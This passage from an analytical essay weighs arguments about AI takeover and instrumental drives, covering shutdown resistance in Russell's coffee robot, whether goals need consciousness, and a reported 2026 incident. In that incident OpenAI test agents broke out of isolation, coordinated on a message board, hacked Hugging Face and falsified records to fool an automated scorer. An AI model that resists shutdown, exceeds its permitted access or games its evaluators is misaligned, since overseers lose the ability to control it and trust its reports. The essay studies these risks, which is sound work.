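Steckler's main objection is what he calls "compounding unlikelihood". A military takeover requires an AI that wants one, that can defeat or deter armed forces, and that people have carelessly given the means to do so. He doesn't think any one of these conditions is impossible to meet, but a takeover requires all three.

He illustrates the second of these conditions with his experience as a company commander, when he was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and weapons. He writes that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with complete control of the internet and the power grid. Armed forces also replace equipment slowly. The Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019.

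This is a strong objection to any scenario in which an AI quickly takes control of today's weapons, but Steckler himself lists other routes. The AI might manufacture its own weapons, or persuade or threaten leaders into ordering their forces to stand down. Although each extra step makes a given route less likely to succeed, having more routes raises the chance that at least one of them works.

For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that a sufficiently capable system has the goal of taking over, and that each of the three routes would then have a 10% chance of working. The overall chance of a takeover is 2% with one route and about 5% with three independent routes. The routes are probably not independent, because a government careless enough to leave one open may well leave the others open too. The overall chance should therefore lie somewhere between those figures, but a scenario that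 follows one route in detail can't show where.

This objection largely does not apply to Taylor's misguided systems, which can do harm without completing any route. Steckler, too, thinks poorly controlled AI poses serious threats well short of a takeover, especially in military use. He expects many remedies for those threats to also help against the worst cases.

### The sudden jump

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that developers must get alignment right on the first try, because AI systems will be too weak to kill everyone until a certain point, after which a misaligned one would succeed. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp transition. They compare AI systems to Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which couldn't take over the world either. If AI systems spend years in that middle range, developers can observe problems and correct them, as engineers did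 with cars and planes.

Kraus makes much the same point. He suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares may have in mind the way human intelligence far surpassed that of chimpanzees once our brains had grown several times larger, but he thinks it far from certain that AI will make a similar jump. Branwen's story depends most on such a jump, while Taylor's doesn't need one. The AI Futures Project's scenario falls in between. Its main author thinks that events would go much the same way in 2030 or 2035 as in 2027, provided AI still improved very quickly once it could do AI research.

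However, gradual progress in ability doesn't guarantee gradual changes in behaviour. Suppose a system will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 50%, and that chance starts near zero and rises by one percentage point a month. Its developers would see good behaviour for about four years before the system made an attempt. Thorstad's "rapid swamping" works in a similar way. Developers can use iteration to fix the problems they see, but a patient, well-calibrated system would show them very few.

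Real systems are unlikely to be uniformly patient and well calibrated. If Taylor is right, some will make hopeless attempts long before any could succeed, which would give developers the kind of warning that Barnett and colleagues expect. But people might not heed it. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a model called Neuro-2 makes a hospital's software faster by removing a safety check, and four patients die. The deaths lead to protests and new laws. One reader objected that the public would soon forget such an accident, and guessed that it would take around 10,000 deaths to change opinion. Kraus makes the opposite criticism of Sable's world, that it reacts too little.

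### What writing a scenario reveals

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027 and AI 2040, defends concrete scenarios in *Plan A* (2026), a post about further research. Most proposals for managing advanced AI are abstract enough to fit many possible futures. This makes them hard to assess, he argues, because a plan that nobody has worked through is more likely to contain hidden difficulties or contradictions. He would like to see many competing scenarios, including both predictions and plans.

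Commenting on the scenario with several competing AIs, for example, Kokotajlo admitted a flaw in the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's own scenario: Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down. He now thinks it would probably find some way to resist. He also hadn't carefully considered what two misaligned systems might do if one obtained a copy of the other. Kokotajlo already accepted the abstract argument that AI systems tend to avoid shutdown, so that argument would not have exposed the inconsistency.

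Kraus doesn't believe the story, but he also draws practical lessons from it that don't depend on how likely it is. For each obstacle Sable overcomes, he sees a way to make a takeover harder, such as taking unreadable reasoning more seriously as a warning sign or tightening security at AI companies and biological laboratories.

The same process can make a scenario a poor guide to probability. The main author of the competing-AI scenario thought the deal between the systems might hold or collapse into world war, and couldn't say which was more likely. He chose to have the deal hold, largely because that was easier to model. Kokotajlo found the resulting events a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he had often seen similar events in the group's tabletop exercises.

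The author was also surprised by how closely his ending resembled the slowdown ending of AI 2027. He had tried two other endings and run into problems with both. He didn't know whether the similarity reflected something real or only his own lack of imagination. He had borrowed the idea of Consensus-1 from AI 2027, and Kokotajlo and Lifland had helped choose the events. Agreement between the two endings is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between forecasters who worked separately.

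Arepo also worries that relying too heavily on scenarios derived from instrumental convergence could do harm by justifying "warlike and nationalistic sentiment". The competing-AI scenario hardly supports such sentiment, since Agent-4 benefits from it, but a reader who remembers only that a rival country's AI might seize the world could easily conclude that their own country should build one first.

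## Whether such drives require consciousness

Takeover scenarios often describe AI systems as wanting things. Many people object that computers don't want anything, so no computer could want to take over the world. The strength of this objection depends on what "want" means, since the word can describe a system's behaviour, its internal workings or its feelings. In this debate, a system is conscious if it has subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system.

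### Four senses of having a goal

A system can have a goal in at least four senses:

- It behaves as if it had a goal, so that its actions tend to bring about some outcome even when obstacles change.
- It represents the goal internally and compares possible actions by how well they serve it.
- It has a goal of its own, and not merely one that somebody gave it.
- It feels a desire for the outcome.

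A system can have a goal in one of these senses and not in others. A navigation app represents a destination and works out the best route but doesn't try to get there. In *The Road to Wanting*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre's experiments on wasps that stock their burrows with crickets. When a wasp left her cricket outside while she inspected the burrow, Fabre moved the cricket. Some wasps dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, up to forty times. In another colony, a wasp seemed to catch on after two or three times and took the cricket straight inside.

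Both kinds of wasp act as if their goal were to store the cricket, but the kind that changed its routine seems to have tracked whether that routine was working. The experiment doesn't show whether either kind felt anything.

The table applies the last three senses to four cases that behave, at least roughly, as if they had a goal. The planner is an imaginary robot controller that models its surroundings, carries out whichever plan scores best and has no experiences.

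| Case | Represents the goal? | Has a goal of its own? | Feels a desire? | Instrumental behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Yes, by scoring positions | No, programmers chose it | Probably not | Protects its pieces but not its plug |
| Corporation | Yes, in plans and budgets | Partly, since it can outlast its founders' intentions | No, though its staff do | Raises capital and lobbies governments |
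| Natural selection | No | No | No | Favours organisms that store food and avoid predators |
| Unconscious planner | Yes | No, if designers chose it | No | Protects anything its model shows to be useful |

The convergence argument starts from the claim that resources and survival help with most goals, where a goal need only be an outcome that the system's behaviour tends towards. It concludes that the system will pursue resources and survival, which can happen with or without foresight. Squirrels bury nuts because squirrels that did so in the past left more descendants, and natural selection didn't have to represent anything to produce this behaviour. But selection favours only what has already worked, so to guard against something new, such as an off switch that nobody has ever pressed, a system has to represent its goal and predict how the switch would affect that goal.

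Goal preservation requires a system that judges the future by its present goal. Conflict with humans requires only that the system needs something people also need, or that people might stop it. None of these conditions involves feelings. It also doesn't matter whether the system chose its goal or was given it, because a system that is switched off can't achieve either kind.

According to an objection in the newsletter Human Progress, no chess engine resists being switched off when it is about to deliver mate, even though it can't win while unplugged. This is true, but the reason is that the engine's model covers only the board, not that the engine lacks consciousness. A conscious engine with the same model wouldn't protect its plug either, while an unconscious engine might if it could predict the effect of being unplugged and do something about it.

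Both sides of the debate cite corporations. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a 2019 Facebook exchange in which Russell calls the corporation a "fixed-objective maximizer." He says fossil-fuel companies began planning for global warming five decades earlier and outwitted the rest of the human race. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses the example against the theory. She credits the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang with the idea that people who imagine a ruthlessly single-minded AI are really picturing a big corporation.

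Corporations show that an entity can pursue money and survival without itself having feelings. But conscious people do most of a corporation's planning, so corporations are poor evidence that planning can work without consciousness. A chess program is better evidence, although it plans in a very simple environment.

### Optimisation without experience

Russell has argued for years that consciousness is irrelevant. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes his view that the main worry is a system's skill at making high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". He judges quality by how well the decisions serve the objective that designers gave the system. But if that objective depends on only some of the variables the system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values.

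For example, suppose a program divides 100 units of water between a factory and a town to maximize the factory's output, which is the square root of the water the factory receives. The program gives the town nothing, although giving it 10 units would reduce the factory's output by only about 5%. It doesn't have to dislike the town to do this, because the objective doesn't count the town's water. If the objective also included the square root of the town's water, at a tenth of the weight, the town would get about 1 unit.

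VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, quotes a thought experiment from Russell's *Human Compatible*. You analyse a program and predict that running it will destroy the human race. You then learn that running it will also create a conscious machine. Russell says this should not change your prediction.

That is correct, but partly because the example assumes you already know what the program will do. Nobody can predict the behaviour of a powerful AI system just by reading its code, so if conscious systems tended to behave differently from unconscious ones, learning that a system was conscious would tell us something about the danger. The thought experiment does show that a machine doesn't need consciousness to be dangerous, provided a program could destroy humanity without it.

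Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the issue by defining wants in terms of behaviour. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, they say that an AI wants an outcome if it reliably steers the world towards it, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change. In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, their best guess is that current AI systems are probably not conscious, though they become less certain of this every year, and that a superintelligence wouldn't have to be. They compare this to a robot arm, which works without the blood that a human arm needs.

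The comparison is only partly convincing. Engineers know what blood does for an arm, so they know what has to replace it. Nobody knows what consciousness does for human planning, if it does anything, so we can't be sure a machine could do the same work by other means.

Most of the philosophical support for defining wants this way comes from Daniel Dennett, who described three ways to predict what something will do. You can take the physical stance and apply the laws of physics. You can take the design stance and assume the thing will work as its designer intended. Or you can take the intentional stance and treat it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, then predicting that it will do whatever serves those wants.

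Only the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, is much use against a strong chess program. In *Will AIs have human-like emotions?*, Yudkowsky and Soares advise asking which move would make the program most likely to win, instead of imagining how a human opponent would feel. Dennett held that if the intentional stance reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system really does have beliefs and desires. The theory of drives depends only on the weaker claim that the predictions are accurate.

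But the intentional stance is easy to misuse, because you have to attribute the right beliefs as well as the right goal. Someone who assumed that a chess engine wants to win and knows about electricity would wrongly expect it to try to stop anyone unplugging it. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accepts that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do so, but questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had preferences.

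The online essay *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argues that being good at long tasks and behaving as if one wanted things are more or less the same. A response on LessWrong objects that a question-answering system might be good at working out which action would produce the most X without wanting X, even in the behavioural sense. If asked about Y instead, it might apply the same skill to Y.

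The distinction between representing a goal and acting on it is sound and doesn't depend on feelings. A system that only answers questions about how to achieve X represents that goal but doesn't act on it. If developers connect it to software that carries out each recommended action and then asks for another, the combined system will behave as if it wanted X. If a user then changes the question to Y, the combined system will pursue Y instead. It has a reason to resist that change only if its answers take account of how they affect the chance that the question will change.

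### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument on the other side in a 2014 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He relied on his 1980 Chinese room thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions written in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the symbols. The answers may be perfect, but the person doesn't understand any of them. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough to produce understanding.

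We can reconstruct his argument about superintelligence as follows:

1. Computers are not conscious, because manipulating symbols doesn't produce consciousness.
2. Without consciousness, a system has no real beliefs, desires or motives.
3. A superintelligent computer could set out on its own to destroy us only if it had a real motive.
4. Therefore, superintelligent computers setting out on their own to destroy us are not a real danger.

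Searle accepted that a conscious person could program robots to kill every human they recognised, but he denied that unconscious machines could turn against us "all by themselves".

Some people reject the second premise. Dennett's account of desire would make it false, and a footnote in *AI Survival Stories* says that at least one of its writers takes talk of AI systems' goals quite literally. Those who think only optimisation matters can accept the first two premises and reject the third. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that his definition was noncommittal about consciousness, and that whether a machine could have "true intentionality" (thoughts that are really about something) seemed irrelevant to the book's concerns. MIRI points out that Searle mentioned neither passage.

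In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that Searle's Chinese room argument works. He notes Searle's admission that a computer program might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. The duplicate would have no real desires, on Searle's view, but it would have internal structures that did the same job. Häggström calls these "z-desires" (z for zombie). A human can form a new desire to wipe out humanity, so the duplicate can form a new z-desire to do so and would then act just as the human would.

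He also gives a more ordinary example, a chess program that plays many fast games against versions of itself and adjusts how it values positions, keeping the changes that help it win. It might come to value highly having both rooks on the c-file when the pawns have a certain structure, even though no programmer specified this. The program has then formed a z-desire as a means to winning, and it moves its rooks there whether or not the desire is real.

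This is a good answer to Searle's suggestion that a machine's aims must come from a conscious programmer. It doesn't establish that an AI system would form a z-desire to kill anyone. Whether it would depends on its goal, its abilities and the other issues that critics such as Thorstad raise. Those questions still matter, although Searle's argument was meant to make them unnecessary.

The third premise seems plausible mainly because "set out to destroy us" is ambiguous. If the phrase refers only to acting on a real motive, the premise is true by definition, but the conclusion then leaves open that a computer could kill everyone without having set out to do so in that sense. If the phrase covers any system that selects a plan involving killing us because the plan scores well, the premise is false. Such a system needs a way of scoring plans and a model of their effects, but not a real motive.

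Searle made a similar argument about information in an exchange with the philosopher Luciano Floridi in The New York Review of Books. He distinguished the information in a conscious mind, which doesn't depend on an observer, from the information in books, computers and temperature gauges, which exists only because conscious people can interpret it. The same would presumably apply to a computer's goals. Floridi thought the distinction too simple, because many things are relational. Whether something is food, for example, depends on both the substance (sand is never food) and the organism that eats it, but it isn't a matter of interpretation.

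We can assess the danger of such drives without settling whether they require consciousness, because a system's effects on its surroundings don't depend on how anyone interprets its internal states. A thermostat turns on the heat in an empty house even if its temperature reading means nothing without a reader.

Searle wrote that inner mental processes are what matter, and that if they are wrong, the resulting behaviour is irrelevant. In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, Hibbard (2014) replies that this is backwards because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour, as shown by Google's effort to make its self-driving cars safe. But Searle's remark was about building an artificial brain that does what real brains do, and inner processes clearly matter for that project. Searle's mistake was to apply a similar standard to a question about danger.

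MIRI gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of defective code in its trading algorithms. The example shows that software can do great harm without malice, but it doesn't show an instrumental drive, since the algorithms weren't gathering resources or protecting themselves as a means to some other goal. MIRI also makes a closer comparison with invasive species, which can drive competitors to extinction without hating them, because they are better at seizing limited resources.

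### Whether survival drives have to evolve

Yann LeCun, then in charge of AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador raised another objection in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article for Scientific American. They accept that machines could be very intelligent, and even sentient, but deny that such machines would have any urge to survive or dominate. They describe intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and this ability doesn't supply the goal. In their view, animals have a survival instinct because natural selection built it into them, and AI systems had no need to evolve one because they didn't go through natural selection.

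LeCun and Zador add that even among animals, intelligence and dominance don't always go together. Orangutans are highly intelligent but live largely solitary lives, and female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. Males of both species do fight over mates, so LeCun and Zador infer that seeking dominance is more closely related to testosterone than to intelligence.

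Their article is persuasive about instincts. There is no reason to expect a machine to enjoy dominating others just because it is clever. But evolution need not be the only source of self-preservation. The theory of instrumental drives proposes another, which the article doesn't discuss.

A commenter on LeCun's post started the 2019 debate by raising this point, which Russell called a simple mathematical observation. In his version of the coffee robot example, the robot can press a button to switch off the human who might otherwise switch it off. The best policy includes pressing the button, although nobody gave the robot hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

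LeCun replied that only an "unbelievably stupid" designer would leave safeguards out of the objective. Such a safeguard would work in Russell's example. Suppose the coffee is worth 1, the human has a 10% chance of switching the robot off, and the robot always succeeds if it stays on. Pressing the button raises the robot's expected reward by 0.1, so a penalty of 0.2 for harming the human would stop it.

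Zador objected that killing people would be risky, because they might retaliate. He thought that an all-powerful robot would have countless other options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that we should also try to avoid a robot that prevents anyone from ever switching it off. The penalty of 0.2 applies only to harming the human, so the robot would still put up the force field. Another participant, Richard Mallah, said that there are too many such caveats to add each one to an objective.

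The disagreement was therefore mainly about how well people can specify and correct objectives, and less about consciousness or evolution. LeCun argued that societies have shaped behaviour through education and laws for millennia, and that machines should be easier to correct because engineers can modify their objectives directly. His example was Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks. Russell thought this proved his point, since a company with many capable people had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions. Both had a case, though Facebook was correcting a system that did not act to prevent the change.

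The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who moderated much of the exchange, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, whereas Russell wasn't willing to take the remaining risk. If failure would kill 8 billion people, a 0.1% chance of it means 8 million expected deaths. That figure could justify substantial safety research even if LeCun was right that a catastrophe was very unlikely.

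LeCun also claimed that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired ones, and cited the orangutan's lack of interest in domination. This is weak evidence, because a largely solitary animal has little use for power over others. In the theory, the strength of an instrumental drive matches the value at stake. If the robot would lose the whole value of the coffee by being switched off, it should give up nearly that much to stay on. LeCun was right that the drive disappears once the coffee has arrived, whereas an instinct would remain.

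AI systems also go through something like natural selection, since training strengthens whatever leads to high scores and developers discard models that do badly. But an animal must survive to reproduce, so evolution favours survival in every generation, whereas being switched off at the end of each training task usually doesn't lower a model's score. Training is therefore more likely to produce a drive for resources, which often help with tasks, than a general fear of being off. Language models might also pick up survival-seeking behaviour from human writing, which often describes people trying to stay alive.

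### Goals that come from outside

Some critics think machines can't have goals of their own. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), S. Abbas Raza argues that people who fear enslavement by AI assume it would have the same sort of autonomy as humans, which he thinks only fully Darwinian evolution could produce.

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo gives a more detailed account in Quanta Magazine. He belongs to the enactive school, which traces cognition to how living things maintain themselves. A cell makes its own components, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. It must take in matter and energy without falling apart, so some things are good for it and others bad. A language model has nothing at stake in this way, because what it writes doesn't affect whether it continues to exist.

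Di Paolo thinks a machine would need a body whose parts depended on one another and could fail before it could care about survival. He imagines a robot that loses skills it doesn't practise but may overheat when it practises them. If asked to do a job, it might suggest waiting until tomorrow, because it would care more about existing than about the task. On this view, self-preservation can't begin as a subgoal. That contradicts the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who told the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals we give it.

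Hinton's argument doesn't require an agent to care about its own existence in Di Paolo's sense, though Di Paolo may well be right about what such caring takes. The two accounts imply different behavior on a task that requires the system's destruction, such as flying a probe into the Sun. A system that preserves itself only as a means would complete the mission, because survival no longer helps. Di Paolo's robot might refuse to go. He used to ask his students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, since it would probably consider Mars too risky and tell them to go instead.

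Companies have little reason to build a machine that cares about itself, because it would be less useful. This makes intrinsic self-concern somewhat less worrying, but it is no reason to expect a useful machine to accept shutdown halfway through its task.

Fourie reaches a similar conclusion from Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. An acorn grows into an oak because of what it is, whereas a bed is for sleeping on only because people made it for that purpose. A bed burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed. Fourie treats AI systems as complex artefacts whose ends come from design, training and deployment. On this view, talk of their goals describes how they function and doesn't imply that they have a nature or will of their own.

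Fourie argues that instrumental goals arise despite this, through what Aristotle called hypothetical necessity, so the point may not support Raza. A house requires bricks and beams in a suitable arrangement, and a bed must be stable and roughly level to be any use for sleeping. The wood has no tendency to meet these requirements, which follow from the end the carpenter chose. Similarly, if training rewards long-range planning and the system then has to work with scarce resources, acquiring more may become necessary even though no designer asked for it.

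The theory of drives is mostly about things that would help a system, so "necessary" is often too strong a word for them. A bed has to be stable to work as a bed, but an AI system can usually finish its task without extra processors, only more slowly or less reliably.

Fourie's account also covers accidental behaviour that no end requires. Aristotle's example is a man who goes to market to buy vegetables and happens to meet somebody who owes him money. In a complex AI system, the training data, a user's request and the surrounding infrastructure may combine in ways nobody planned and produce what looks like an instrumental goal. A single case of an AI system acquiring something useful therefore doesn't establish that it has a drive to do so.

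Ends that come from outside may still be unintended, as with the CoinRun agent that ignored the coin. Fourie concludes that developers should manage instrumental goals, for example by reducing how far ahead a system plans, instead of trying to eliminate them like software bugs.

### How consciousness could still matter

VanRullen treats intelligence and consciousness as separate dimensions, and argues that the risk of extinction rises with intelligence but doesn't directly depend on consciousness. If we could make a current AI system conscious without changing its abilities, he writes, we would have a conscious entity about as intelligent as a cockroach, a mouse or perhaps a parrot. He calls this analogy deceptive, but the logic holds at any level of ability, because adding consciousness alone to a highly capable system wouldn't give it any new means of doing harm.

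His main exception is what he calls "conscious supremacy", the possibility that some advanced abilities require consciousness. Researchers have associated consciousness with general reasoning, with monitoring one's own thinking and with connecting words to perception and action. If highly capable AI required consciousness, companies racing to build it would create conscious systems, deliberately or not, and the systems capable enough to be dangerous would also be conscious.

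This possibility suggests a better version of Searle's argument. If dangerous planning required consciousness, and computers couldn't be conscious, computers could never become dangerous planners. If there were a 30% chance that such planning requires consciousness and, given that it does, a 50% chance that computers can't be conscious, there would be a 15% chance that we are safe for this reason. But Searle couldn't easily use this version, because he admitted that an unconscious program might duplicate all the outward behavior a human brain produces. The progress of AI agents also counts against it. If today's agents are unconscious, a good deal of long-range planning doesn't require consciousness, and if they are conscious, then computers can be conscious.

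Consciousness might also make AI systems safer. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano, whom VanRullen quotes, considers consciousness the root of empathy and writes that without it, "our computers are sociopaths". An AI system that knew what pain was like might be reluctant to cause it. At least two companies aim to develop artificial consciousness partly for this reason.

VanRullen suggests only that empathy could help, and he points out that it hasn't stopped humans from building nuclear weapons. A conscious system might also have experiences so unlike ours that it felt no sympathy for us. Its restraint would depend on how much weight it gave our interests in its decisions, and an unconscious system could in principle give them the same weight. Empathy might still instil concern for our interests more reliably than a list of rules, but there is no evidence yet that it would.

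Conscious suffering could give an AI system a motive that the theory of drives doesn't include. VanRullen describes a future in which people treat conscious AI systems as mindless tools, and an otherwise harmless system turns on humanity because of its mistreatment. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject a version of this idea, even though it would support their conclusion. They think it is anthropomorphic to expect AI systems to resent unpaid work and seek revenge.

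Resentment doesn't follow from suffering. A system in pain would have a reason to make the pain stop, but it could do this by refusing work, gaining control over its conditions or asking its developers to switch it off. Suffering might therefore weaken the drive for survival. Fear of death would strengthen it, and unlike an instrumental drive, the fear could persist after the system had finished all its tasks. VanRullen notes that a system could also be conscious without feeling anything as good or bad.

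Whether an AI system can suffer matters morally even if it doesn't affect what the system does. MIRI draws a comparison with bears, whose behavior we can predict without knowing whether they are conscious, although the answer affects how we ought to treat them. If AI systems have experiences that matter to them, shutting down or retraining one might wrong it, and people would have to weigh that against the risk of leaving it running.

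Experts disagree widely about how likely AI consciousness is. *AI and Consciousness* reports that in 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25%, while Hinton said in 2025 that AI systems were already conscious. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) proposes asking instead whether a system's states are good or bad for it (their valence), because this may be easier to assess.

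Appearing conscious could also help a system avoid being switched off. Russell's coffee robot had a 10% chance of being switched off and an 85.5% chance of success. If its owner came to believe that it was afraid, and the chance of a shutdown fell to 4%, its chance of success would rise to about 91%. An unconscious planner would therefore have a reason to act frightened. A system that really was afraid might say the same things, so a system's pleas would be poor evidence of whether it was afraid. VanRullen worries that people who wrongly believe an AI is conscious might even harm themselves or others for its sake.

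## What AI systems have done in tests and incidents

An AI system's pleas are poor evidence of what it feels, but its actions can be good evidence of an instrumental drive. Ideally, the behaviour would meet four conditions:

- It serves a goal that the system is pursuing.
- Nobody asked for it.
- It appears in systems with quite different goals.
- It becomes more common when it would help more, and less common when it would help less.

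An instrumental drive, unlike a habit or an intrinsic drive, depends on how useful the behaviour is for the agent's goal. Suppose an agent takes processors without permission in 80 of 100 runs in which they would speed up its task. If it also takes them in 78 of 100 runs in which they would make no difference, usefulness hardly explains its behaviour. If it takes them in only 5 of those runs, usefulness explains nearly all of it. The drive depends on how useful the agent expects the processors to be, so an agent that wrongly expects them to help can act on an instrumental drive and gain nothing.

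It matters whether a behavior appears across a variety of goals, because the theory is about means that many goals share. An agent that breaks into a database to get the one file it needs has an instrumental goal but may have no general tendency to seek access.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack from start to finish, but the company didn't yet know whose system it was. The intruder had gained access to several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

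Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Each task gives an agent a program with a known security flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI hadn't given the agents direct access to the internet. It described the models as "hyperfocused" on the test and reported that they had broken into Hugging Face to get solutions.

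In a later technical report, OpenAI traced the behaviour to training runs in May. One agent had to complete a spreadsheet but couldn't open the files it needed, and it spent a long time looking for a way around the restriction. A few days later, an agent that lacked a file of protein data left a note on a shared internal service, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and began to leave their own.

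In late June, agents working on ExploitGym took control of that service, and their heavy use of it caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for OpenAI's response did not realise how significant the communication between agents was.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events of the following week. The three researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading messages and records of the agents' reasoning. After testing resumed, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible set up a new message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of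 them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to Wijk and colleagues, most of the agents had found a way within hours to work out the hidden string for any task, so they were not looking for answers. They hesitated to submit the string because they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They mainly tried to fool this scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mostly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

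The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer didn't read their records, so submitting the strings would have earned them a perfect score. The attack resembles Taylor's misguided power-seeking in that the agents carried out difficult steps skilfully but misjudged whether those steps would help.

### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. An agent could have more than one reason.

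| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

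The 66 agents with a broader interest in infrastructure and credentials are the most relevant to the theory, because general-purpose access is useful for many things besides one test. But the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, produced the classifications, and the investigators found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying.

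Some of the agents' decisions clearly depended on what they expected to gain. The agent that coordinated much of the work hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in the test, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack when other agents found no connection. Another agent planned a risky experiment to learn about the scorer, but gave it up after estimating that it would help in less than 5% of cases and might have a more than 20% chance of ruining the agent's own task. An agent that wanted information for its own sake would have had less reason to stop.

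The tasks that agents discussed on the message board are also what we'd expect if agents sought outside help when they couldn't succeed without it. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. However, agents also work longer on tasks they can't solve, and OpenAI found that agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the board, so some of them may just have had more time to find it.

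These accounts show little sign of self-preservation. Several agents ended their own runs, or risked doing so, to gather information for the others, sometimes under considerable pressure. Many had little to lose because they thought the scorer would fail them anyway. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." In AI 2027, Agent-4's copies also accept shutdown for the sake of the group.

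But an agent that cared only about its own score had no reason to help the others. OpenAI says it trains its models to work together through an official tool, and that this habit probably carried over to the message board. If so, much of the cooperation was a trained habit that happened to make the group more powerful, rather than something each agent chose as a means to its own goal.

The agents generally knew that they were breaking the rules. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. One agent refused to take part. Another considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but consulted the message board first and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be manipulative. Such scruples rarely made much difference, and no agent tried to alert a human. Agents also tried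 to falsify records of their actions, almost always to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

### Instrumental convergence or task-chasing

Several experts objected to headlines about a "rogue" AI. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said the system had done what OpenAI asked by cheating, and denied that it had run amok. Oli Buckley, also a cybersecurity professor, made a similar point in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*. He said that if you ask a dog to fetch a ball and leave the garden gate open, it may run to the park for the easiest one, but you wouldn't say it had gone rogue.

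Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, takes the opposite view in *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. He agrees that in some sense the AI was only doing what OpenAI had told it to do, but says this is how misalignment was always going to work. The paperclip maximiser, too, only does what somebody told it to. He considers the incident a perfect example of the process in AI 2027, in which training on long tasks gives a system goals based on success, including a general goal of becoming more capable.

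The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Omohundro's chess robot robs banks because it is pursuing its task, so the theory is consistent with OpenAI's agents pursuing theirs. Buckley's comparison also leaves out the important fact, which emerged only later, that most of these agents seem to have known Hugging Face was off limits, while a dog doesn't know that about the park. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, though not if it implied malicious goals.

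Woodward and Buckley are right that the agents' goal was narrow. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they had plans for the world after it. This falls far short of Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

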